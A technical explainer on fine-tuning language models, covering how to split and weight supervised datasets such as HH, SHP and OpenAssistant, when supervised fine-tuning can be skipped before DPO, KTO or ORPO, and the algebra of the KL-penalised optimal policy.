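The safe way to split the data is by whole post, conversation or message tree, rather than by random pairs. If one pair from a Reddit post is in the training data and another from the same post is in the test data, the model has already seen the test question and at least one answer to it. HH has a similar problem, because the prompt for the fourth comparison in a conversation contains most of what was in the first three. The same split has to apply to preference training, because a prompt held out of SFT but used for DPO is no longer a fair test of the final model.

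### Setting the proportions

The easiest way to combine datasets is to concatenate them, so each source's share depends on its size. The HALOs commands list the three datasets without weights, which suggests that Archangel used this method.

Another way is to set quotas. A developer might take 18,000 examples from each source, or decide that OpenAssistant should make up a fifth of the mixture because its replies most resemble an assistant's. Quotas are easy to understand, but they either discard data from the large sources or repeat data from the small ones.

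A compromise is to sample each source with a probability proportional to its size raised to a power α. If source $i$ has $n_i$ examples, its share is

$$s_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 1 this formula gives the same shares as concatenation, and at α = 0 every source gets an equal share. Values in between reduce the shares of large sources and increase those of small ones. Developers of multilingual models use the same formula to keep English from dominating languages with less text.

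This example uses round sizes of 160,000 examples for HH, 100,000 for SHP and 18,000 for OpenAssistant. These are illustrative and not the sizes used for Archangel, although the first two are close to the number of comparisons in HH and the number of training pairs in Majkutewicz's version of SHP. At α = 0.5 the formula uses the square roots of the sizes, 400, 316 and 134. These total 850, so OpenAssistant's share is 134/850, or about 16%. The last two rows of the table show how often the average example would appear in a run of 278,000 examples, the combined size of the three sources.

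| | HH | SHP | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples available | 160,000 | 100,000 | 18,000 |
| Share at α = 1 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Share at α = 0.5 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Share at α = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Uses per example at α = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Uses per example at α = 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 more than doubles OpenAssistant's share and hardly changes SHP's. The model then trains on each OpenAssistant example two or three times and never trains on some of HH. Repetition isn't necessarily harmful; InstructGPT's supervised training made 16 passes over its data. But it makes the model more likely to memorise the habits of the few enthusiasts who wrote much of OpenAssistant.

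A source's share of examples can also misstate its influence on training, because the SFT loss has one term for every token in a response. If the average reply had 50 tokens in HH, 100 in SHP and 200 in OpenAssistant, the three sources would supply about 25%, 40% and 35% of the tokens in the loss at α = 0.5. HH would have the most examples but the least influence, unless the developer averaged the loss within each response first.

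### What goes wrong in a mixture

The largest source may set the style. If the sources were simply concatenated at the sizes above, more than half of the examples would come from HH, whose replies were generated by Anthropic's models from 2022 or earlier. A developer can correct this by changing each source's share of the mix, but it's harder to correct for sources that answer the same kind of prompt in different ways.

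Nothing in the shared format tells the model which source an example came from. The model that would minimise the SFT loss therefore answers each prompt with a blend of the sources:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,p_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{s_i\,q_i(x)}{\sum_j s_j\,q_j(x)}$$

Here $p_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that source $i$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $q_i(x)$ is how common that prompt is in the source. The weight $w_i(x)$ is the fraction of examples with prompt $x$ that come from source $i$. A real model only approximates this, since it has to generalise to prompts it hasn't seen.

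About a quarter of SHP is about cooking and baking. If cooking made up 2% of HH and 5% of OpenAssistant (invented figures), SHP would supply 86% of the cooking examples at α = 1 and 84% at α = 0.5. The model should then answer most cooking questions like a Reddit user. A mixture can look balanced overall while one source dominates a subject, and changing α does very little to prevent this. To fix the imbalance, a developer has to balance the mixture by subject as well as by source, or rewrite the answers in one style.

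The model can also learn a mix of behaviours within a single subject. If half the medical examples warn the user to see a doctor and the other half give a blunt diagnosis, the model learns to do each about half the time rather than a sensible average of the two. Preference training can later favour one of these behaviours, which is part of why a messy mixture may do less lasting damage than its SFT results suggest.

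Duplicates unintentionally change the weighting of the training data. A popular question can appear in several sources, and several HH examples can share most of a conversation. A prompt that appears ten times counts ten times in the loss, and if its responses disagree, the model learns all of them.

Missing or inconsistent end-of-turn markers can make a model continue past the end of its answer, often by writing the user's next message. A model learns to stop by learning to produce the marker that ends a reply. Examples from a source without the marker don't teach it to stop, and if two sources use different markers, the software may recognise only one of them.

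Ethayarajh and colleagues print a reply that shows what this kind of failure looks like. They asked the 30-billion-parameter Llama, after SFT and DPO, for television series similar to *Breaking Bad*. It recommended two, with asterisks in place of the titles, then made up the user's next question, answered it and continued for several more turns. They don't attribute this to the markers, and DPO may have caused it, since the version with SFT alone stopped after two sentences, without naming any series. But inconsistent markers would produce much the same result, so a developer who sees this kind of reply should check the data before changing the training method.

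### How recent open mixtures differ

Newer open mixtures are larger, and language models wrote most of their responses. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them: SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built for its small SmolLM2 models, and the SFT data for Tülu 3.

The Tülu 3 mixture has about 940,000 examples. The Allen Institute first filtered existing collections, among them OpenAssistant and WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT. It then looked for gaps in mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following, and filled them with prompts that GPT-4o generated using various personas. About 36% of the examples are mathematics, and 95% have a single turn.

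SmolTalk has about 1.1 million examples and is more conversational, with several turns in 70% of them. Its largest new component uses Magpie, which gives an assistant model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model writes a plausible request and then answers it. The developers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write examples of summarising, rewriting and following constraints, and added existing collections for mathematics, code and long documents. Both teams removed examples that shared runs of words with benchmark questions, which serves the same purpose as keeping test prompts out of HH or SHP.

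#### How TuluTalk scores and selects examples

Djuhera and colleagues used the two mixtures to build a third, TuluTalk. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label every example with one of 12 task categories, a prompt quality rating from very poor to excellent, and a response quality score. The score ranged from 0 to 5 for multi-turn examples and was open-ended for single-turn ones. Labelling failed for less than 3% of the examples.

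Single-turn examples were kept separate from longer conversations because poor prompts in single-turn examples tended to get poor responses. In longer conversations, the user often clarified a vague request later, so a poor opening could still lead to a good answer.

The first selection rule kept only excellent prompts whose responses scored 5 (for multi-turn dialogues) or above the median (for single-turn ones). Applied to samples of about 100,000 examples from each mixture, it left about 80,000. Llama 3.1 8B was worse at following instructions and writing code when trained on this selection than when trained on either original sample. The filter had removed too many examples of certain kinds of task. Requests for information, for example, made up 12% of the selection, compared with 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk.

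Djuhera and colleagues then added about 3,000 examples from the categories that had shrunk, applying slightly lower standards to either the prompt or the response. The model's score rose from 66.6% to 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 48.8% to 51.2% on the coding test HumanEval. Its average over 14 benchmarks rose only from 48.3 to 48.6, still slightly below the 48.9 for the SmolTalk sample.

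With the full datasets, the revised rule selected 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 has and 27% fewer than SmolTalk. After SFT on TuluTalk, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.6, compared with 51.4 for SmolTalk and 50.3 for Tülu 3. TuluTalk therefore gives about the same quality as SmolTalk with much less training. It is unclear how much of this is due to the scoring, because the main comparisons don't include a random blend of the two mixtures with the same number of examples. Tülu 3 and SmolTalk have different strengths, so combining them may alone account for part of the result.

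#### Scores instead of votes

Developers now build preference pairs in a similar way. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models from Switzerland, they gathered responses of widely varying quality to each prompt, had a judge score them, and used the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Of the 245,898 pairs, 86.5% have a chosen response scoring at least 4.9 out of 5, and 96.7% have a rejected response scoring below 2. The average gap between the two scores is 3.8 points.

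This solves some of the problems with HH and SHP. Each response has a score, so a developer can see whether the winner is good or merely better than a terrible alternative, and the chosen responses could also serve as SFT targets. But the scores are only as good as the judge. If it gives nearly every winner the top score, the scores can't separate good answers from excellent ones, and its stylistic preferences will affect the whole dataset. In HH, the comparable risk came from a group of about 20 workers.

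### How far the three older datasets are still in use

Of the three, OpenAssistant is most clearly present in recent SFT data, as a small part of the mix that the Allen Institute filtered for Tülu 3. HH is now used mainly as preference data. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the documentation for a commercial training service, offers it alongside two newer datasets, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. It also says that DPO needs a starting model that already tends to write responses like those in the preference data. This is hard to meet with HH, since few current models write like Anthropic's did in 2022.

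SHP still appears in research on preference methods, such as Kim and colleagues' 2024 work, but it has no obvious role in the newer SFT mixtures. The project behind Archangel has also largely moved away from SHP. Most examples in the revised README for its code, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, use UltraFeedback, and the original Archangel code is in a legacy branch. One set of instructions is still described as training a Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback and SHP, but the command loads UltraFeedback and a local file, not SHP.

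## What happens when supervised fine-tuning is skipped or kept small

In most experiments, running DPO or KTO directly on the base model works less well than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by preference training. A developer who already has preference pairs might still want to skip SFT, because building a supervised mixture takes a lot of work and the pairs already contain good responses. A small amount of SFT often gives most of the improvement, and on some tests models score higher without any.

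### What SFT supplies

SFT most obviously teaches a model a format, which is to answer in the assistant's turn and then stop. In mathematics, format also affects accuracy, because a model that writes out its steps usually solves more problems than one that gives only a number.

SFT also makes the model's own responses good enough to be worth comparing. Many developers create preference pairs by drawing several responses from the supervised model and marking a good one as chosen and a bad one as rejected. This fails if every response is bad. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. An attempt succeeded only if the model found the flaw in the original code and recognised that the repaired version no longer had it. With eight attempts at each test case, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least once in 22% of cases before SFT and in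 35% afterwards. If the training cases are similar to the test cases, SFT gives DPO many more cases with a good response to prefer.

DPO also works best when its reference model, from which it measures change, is close to the preference data. Ideally, the supervised model writes both responses in every pair and then serves as the reference. This is rarely possible with public datasets, so Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred responses, as they did for HH. The fine-tuning reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the pairs.

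SFT also makes up for a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. The SFT loss falls only when the good response itself becomes more likely.

### DPO and KTO without SFT

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the Pythia and Llama base models on the combined HH, SHP and OpenAssistant data, using DPO or KTO, with and without SFT. They had GPT-4 compare the results with the responses that SFT would have used as targets. Without SFT, the DPO models wrote far longer responses, rambling and making up entire conversations, including the user's side. The KTO models trained without SFT wrote responses of roughly the usual length.

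KTO alone beat DPO alone for all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. At 13 and 30 billion, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO. No other method in the comparison did as well without SFT as with it. The Pythia models showed no significant difference between KTO and DPO, so the choice may matter only when the base model is capable enough. SFT does not fully prevent rambling in DPO models, as the reply about *Breaking Bad* showed.

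In the KTO experiment, skipping SFT removed a stage of training but no examples, because KTO trains on all of the chosen responses, including those used for SFT. The result shows that KTO can replace SFT on this data, but not that the model didn't need good responses to imitate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also report results for Llama-3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with model-written responses and ratings from GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model, KTO alone scored 11.25 and SFT followed by KTO scored 10.59. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, SFT plus KTO did better, with 60.20% against 57.92% for KTO alone. That gap is about 30 of 1,319 questions, so some of it could be chance. The two versions also used different values of β, 0.10 without SFT and 0.05 with it, because these are recommended settings rather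 than a controlled comparison.

Starting from Meta's assistant version of Llama-3 8B, which had already gone through extensive assistant training, mattered far more here than whether one round of SFT came before KTO. After KTO, this model scored 18.86 on AlpacaEval and 76.42% on GSM8K.

#### Why KTO copes better

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO can do without SFT because it keeps response length stable. Its loss offers a more basic explanation:

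$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(g-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-g)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss, and $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model being trained and the reference model. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, normally both 1, set how much desirable and undesirable responses count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. The loss for a desirable response falls as $g$ rises above $z_0$. If training raises $g$ by moving the whole model far from the reference, $z_0$ rises as well and the loss hardly improves.

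Unlike DPO, KTO gives each response its own term. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has lowered $g$ to −50 for the rejected response in a pair but left it unchanged for the chosen one. DPO scales its push on both responses by a single factor, which depends on the gap between their $g$ values and is now about 1% of its initial value. Training on this pair has therefore nearly stopped, even though the chosen response is no more likely than before. In KTO, with $z_0$ near zero, the push on the rejected response has also nearly vanished, but the chosen response still gets its full upward push.

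In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran KTO on desirable responses only. With β at 0.01, the model averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same responses. KTO is nearly a form of SFT in that setting.

Skipping SFT makes KTO take slightly more compute, because developers have to estimate $z_0$ throughout training. If the model has first had SFT on the same desirable responses used for KTO, the estimate quickly approaches zero and they can drop it.

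#### The same question with Mistral 7B

If this explanation is right, other methods that directly raise the probability of the chosen response should also work without SFT. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO on Mistral 7B. IPO trains the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target, and CPO adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response to a loss like DPO's. They trained one set of models from the base model and another from a version fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of 200,000 dialogues generated with GPT-3.5. The preference data was about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

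The results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversational answers out of 10, fit the explanation. Without SFT, the DPO and IPO models scored below the model trained only with SFT, while the KTO and CPO models scored about as well as models that had SFT first. The results on the other benchmarks are very different. The table gives scores on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, the model trained only with SFT scored 26.8 on GSM8K and 43.7 on TruthfulQA.

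| Method | GSM8K, no SFT | GSM8K, SFT first | TruthfulQA, no SFT | TruthfulQA, SFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.0 | 30.6 | 51.2 | 44.8 |
| IPO | 19.9 | 31.3 | 52.3 | 41.4 |
| CPO | 34.2 | 27.9 | 50.0 | 45.1 |
| KTO | 42.2 | 34.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 |

Except for IPO on GSM8K, every method did better without SFT. All four also scored 2.6 to 3.5 points higher without it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on general chat from GPT-3.5 weakened abilities Mistral already had, and preference training didn't restore them. The tables don't include scores for the base model, so we can't tell how much SFT took away and how much preference training added.

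The DPO model without SFT was worse in conversation but better at school mathematics. The GSM8K prompts included five worked examples, which show a base model how to set out a solution. MT-Bench prompts don't include such examples, so the model must already have learned how an assistant answers.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Developers can also use an amount of SFT between none and a full run. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT demonstrations and preference pairs. They trained and tested models on each of four tasks separately.

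| Task | Training data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts with summaries, and comparisons of summaries | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference |
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two sets of rated responses | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to one from the HH test set |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3 prompts with precise constraints | Automatic checks in the IFEval benchmark |
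| School mathematics | Prompts from GSM8K and Tülu 3 with model-written solutions | Correct answers on GSM8K |

Raghavendra and colleagues tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each. The main experiments used DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and others covered KTO and smaller models, for a total of more than 1,000 runs. To reduce the compute needed, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

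With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using them all for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. With more examples, combining SFT and preference data did better, and the best share of preference data tended to grow with the total. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs) did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). The extra demonstrations may even have made the preference stage less useful.

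These comparisons assume that a demonstration costs as much as a preference pair. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to create the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011. Published figures for human work suggest a ratio between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1. The researchers also simulated ratios from 10 to 1 to 1 to 5. Under most of these, doing some SFT and then spending more on preference data worked better. Spending mainly on SFT made sense only for small budgets, or if demonstrations were much cheaper than judgements.

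The advice to favour preference data still includes some SFT. When DPO started from the base model, the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model got better at summarising and following instructions as the number of preference pairs grew, but its mathematics improved only modestly. SFT alone steadily improved models of every size.

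### The cold start in mathematics

Preference optimisation without prior SFT creates what Raghavendra and colleagues call a cold-start problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a budget of 10,000 examples, using 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. Even the small amounts of SFT greatly improved mathematics performance with both DPO and KTO. Instruction following improved more gradually.

They report that spending under 10% of the budget on SFT improved results by "15 - 20%" on tests like GSM8K, but don't specify whether these are percentage points or a relative gain. A model that started at 40% correct would reach 55% to 60% in the first case and 46% to 48% in the second. Either would be a good improvement from at most 1,000 demonstrations.

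One test question shows what the demonstrations changed. A shopper can buy either a pair of boots or two pairs of heels, which together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200, with no working. After 10,000 preference pairs and no SFT, the model wrote numbered lines but set up the problem wrongly and repeated the same useless sum. After 1,000 demonstrations, it followed the required format exactly and correctly calculated that the heels cost $99, but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs, it gave the right answer in the right format.

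The average lengths of 50 responses fit the same pattern. The base model averaged 289 characters, and solutions in the training data averaged 457. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the model averaged 426, and adding 9,000 pairs raised this to 446. With 10,000 pairs and no SFT, it averaged 568, often because it rambled. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a more severe form of this with DPO in dialogue.

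#### How far the reference model explains it

Raghavendra and colleagues' explanation is that step-by-step solutions are too different from the base model's usual answers. DPO tends to keep the model near its reference, which here is a base model that often replies with a single word or phrase. A little SFT moves the reference to the step-by-step format, so DPO can then improve the solutions without moving the model far from it.

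They tested this by lowering β, which lets the trained model move further from the reference model. DPO on the base model then did slightly better at mathematics with both 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. This improvement supports their explanation, but it should have been much larger if staying close to the reference model were the main obstacle.

The pairs probably cause some of the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues generated both responses in each mathematics pair with a Llama model already trained with SFT on 1,000 solutions, so many pairs will contain two step-by-step solutions that open the same way. If both begin with "Step 1", the probability of those words adds the same amount to $g$ for the chosen and the rejected response, and cancels out of the DPO loss. If a base model starts one answer in 10,000 this way, DPO does not directly train it to do so more often. In SFT, those opening words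 would add about 9.2 to the loss, probably more than any other part of the solution.

KTO has much the same difficulty at the start, because it pushes desirable responses up and undesirable ones down, and these pushes cancel out on any words that both share. That would explain why KTO also benefited from a little SFT in mathematics, even though it did well without SFT in dialogue. The rejected responses in the pairs also don't include examples of the base model's own unwanted tendency to give one-line answers.

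The comparison is also somewhat unfair to training without SFT. The listed learning rate for preference training, which sets how large each update is, is the same with or without SFT, although a base model has to change more. The "no SFT" runs still depended on 1,000 demonstrations that weren't counted in their budget, because the preference pairs came from a supervised model.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem by training the model on its own responses. If a base model rambles or gives a one-word answer, the reward model can give that response a low score. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) uses RLMT, a method in which the model reasons in writing before it answers and a reward model scores the result. Applied directly to base models, RLMT gave them chat abilities without SFT. Versions that reasoned first did better than those that didn't, especially in chat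 and creative writing. But the model still has to produce some good responses for the method to reward. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did much worse without SFT than with it on the harder task of finding security flaws.

### Combining the two losses

Another way to save a stage is to do imitation and preference training together. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), introduced in 2024, needs no reference model and starts from a base model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write its loss in a form equivalent to

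$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, adjusted for length by taking the geometric mean over their tokens. The first term is the SFT loss. The second compares the odds of the two responses, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

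If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.25, the odds are 1 and 1/3. The SFT term is 0.69 and the unweighted comparison term is 0.29. With λ at 0.1, a typical setting, the comparison adds only 0.03 to the loss. Most of the training signal is ordinary imitation of the chosen response, so ORPO doesn't really skip SFT.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether combining the losses is better than keeping them apart. ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, both improved when the combined loss was replaced with SFT followed by training on the comparison term alone. The SFT stage used UltraFeedback, the same dataset as the preference stage, so the gain didn't come from new data. The researchers also tuned the settings in each case and let the one-stage versions train for up to two epochs, or passes through the data, to keep the amount of training similar.

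Adding a β setting to the comparison term improved ORPO and ASFT further. After careful tuning, however, none of the tested methods did better than DPO with SFT, though KTO wasn't included. A developer who chooses ORPO therefore gets a simpler process and saves memory, but shouldn't expect a better model.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also got poor results from ORPO. They trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. The average was 35.9 before preference training, 35.7 after ORPO, 36.1 after DPO and 39.9 after KTO. But this experiment used ORPO after SFT, so it didn't test ORPO's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need a separate SFT stage.

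### How much SFT is enough

After finding that a separate SFT stage helps, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much data it needs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven amounts of UltraChat, from 1% to 100% of its 207,865 dialogues, and applied each preference method to each resulting model. With 5% to 10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval score they achieved with the full dataset.

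This resembles the 10% in *Balancing the Budget*, but the amounts of data are very different. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues needed at most 1,000 solutions. A narrow task with one fixed format should need fewer examples than general conversation. Neither percentage is a rule for mixtures of other sizes.

#### A case where more SFT helped

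For the security task, Li and colleagues found that longer SFT kept helping. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for one to five epochs (developers of general assistants usually stop after one or two) on correct analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then applied DPO or ORPO. Increasing SFT from one epoch to five raised the success rate after DPO by 34.9% in relative terms, and after ORPO by 14.5%. ORPO did better than DPO after one epoch of SFT, but DPO overtook it with more epochs.

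More SFT could help DPO by improving both the starting model and the preference pairs, which came from the supervised model's own responses. ORPO's pairs came from the stronger model, so they didn't depend on Qwen3-4B's progress, and ORPO's loss already includes imitation.

Most of the improvement came from SFT, which doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate from 7.45% to 14.95%. Adding ORPO after SFT raised it to 15.13%, and adding DPO instead raised it to 16.94%. The model largely lacked the skill of analysing code for subtle flaws, so it had more to learn from a stronger model's solutions than a change of format. The benefit of longer SFT didn't extend to reinforcement learning, which did worse after five epochs of SFT than after three.

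#### A case where it made no difference

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) obtained almost the same accuracy with and without SFT before DPO. They trained GPT-2, an old 124-million-parameter model, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and nine epochs of SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. They ran each version only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

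The task leaves little for SFT to add. There are only two possible answers, and each preference pair sets the correct one against the wrong one. If the correct answer has probability $p$, the wrong one has $1-p$, and lowering one necessarily raises the other. DPO can't leave the good response behind, as it can with open-ended text. Feng and Yang also print their DPO loss without a reference model. With two answers and β = 1, it becomes

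$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\log p$$

which is exactly the SFT loss. They used β = 0.2, which changes the strength of the updates but not their direction for any example. DPO without SFT was therefore nearly the same as SFT.

They also had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines, this time always with SFT before DPO. The training set had only 131 poems. Of the three ways of building preference pairs, two raised the score for overlap with Shakespeare's text, by 0.19 and 0.28 points, and the third didn't improve it. The supervised model's own score varied by about 0.28 points across repeated samples, so DPO may not have helped here either.

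### Why the results differ

The findings conflict most over mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO needed some SFT to do well on GSM8K, Saeidi and colleagues found that DPO did better without it, and the Llama-3 results for KTO lie in between. Differences in how the models were tested probably explain much of the conflict. Saeidi and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used eight. Raghavendra and colleagues gave none, and told the model to follow a format that base models often ignored. SFT has less to add when the prompt already shows how to set out a solution.

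The supervised data also differed. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on correct solutions to GSM8K training problems, so SFT taught the skill they tested, while Saeidi and colleagues used general conversations. It seems reasonable that the first kind of SFT would help with mathematics and the second would not, which would make the two results compatible. One could check this by testing both kinds of supervised model with and without worked examples in the prompt.

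Whether SFT can be skipped also depends on the base model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO could do without SFT on Llama models only if they had at least 13 billion parameters, but 7 billion were enough for Mistral on MT-Bench, and 8 billion were nearly enough for Llama-3. Newer base models have usually seen more question-and-answer text, or even whole chats with assistants, so they may have learned part of the format in pretraining. Small models, such as the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, did worse without SFT. GPT-2 was the exception only because its task had two fixed answers.

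Ethayarajh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the older dialogue mixture, and it supports SFT before DPO but not necessarily before KTO. They compared a full supervised stage with none, so their experiment doesn't show how little SFT would have been enough. Results on other data suggest that a fraction of the mixture might do, at least for learning to answer as an assistant and then stop. A small supervised set would also be practical to choose by hand, which would keep out placeholders, jokes about raspberry stains and the harmful replies in HH.

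## How the reference model constrains preference training

The supervised model usually becomes the reference model for preference training, whatever the size of the supervised mixture. For a given reward and β, simple algebra shows how far the best possible model would depart from this reference model.

### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and suppose that training can set the probability of each response freely. RLHF then looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1 and maximise

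$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

There is a short solution in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). It adds a term $\lambda\big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\big)$ to enforce the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

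Both β and λ are the same for every response, so $\log\pi(y)$ must equal $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the best model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

We multiply the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1.

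A derivative of zero doesn't prove that this is the maximum, but an identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does. For any model π,

$$\beta\log Z(x)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So no model can score above $\beta\log Z(x)$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it.

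Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Fortunately it cancels when we compare two responses, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

The log-odds between two responses change by the difference in their rewards divided by β, wherever they started.

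### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and only two responses are possible. The better one has a probability of 1% under the reference model, or odds of 1 to 99. A reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20, and raises the probability to about 17%. An advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by $e^5$, or about 148, and raises it to about 60%. If the better response starts with a probability of one in a million, it needs an advantage of about 1.38 to reach even odds.

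| Starting probability | After an advantage of 0.3 | After 0.5 | After 1.0 | Advantage needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 94% | over 99.9% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 17% | 60% | 99.6% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 69% | 0.92 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 1.38 |

The second case stops at 60% because of the penalty. Moving from 1% to 60% raises the average reward by 0.295 and the penalty by 0.209. Moving from 1% to 100% would raise the reward by 0.495 but the penalty by 0.461, which leaves a smaller net gain.

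In the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 1.38 means that 80% of people prefer the better response. This four-to-one majority multiplies the model's odds of giving the better response by $4^{1/\beta}$, which at β = 0.1 is $4^{10}$, or just over a million. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this value of β best for DPO in most settings, so in principle the usual penalty allows very large changes. At β = 1, the same majority would multiply the odds by only 4, raising a response's probability from 1% to about 4%.

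Real prompts have countless possible responses, and any one long response is extremely unlikely. But the same calculation works for a group of responses with equal rewards, such as all polite refusals, because each gets the same multiplier.

### Hard and soft limits

If the reference model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise it, because the formula multiplies by that zero. Enough reward can make any other response common, but at β = 0.1, each tenfold decrease in its probability under the reference model takes another 0.23 points of reward to offset.

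A language model's output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the hard limit hardly ever applies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model under a KL penalty then also gives every response some probability, including the bad ones. If a harmful response starts at 10% and its reward is 0.5 below the alternative's, the best model still produces it about once in 1,300 attempts.

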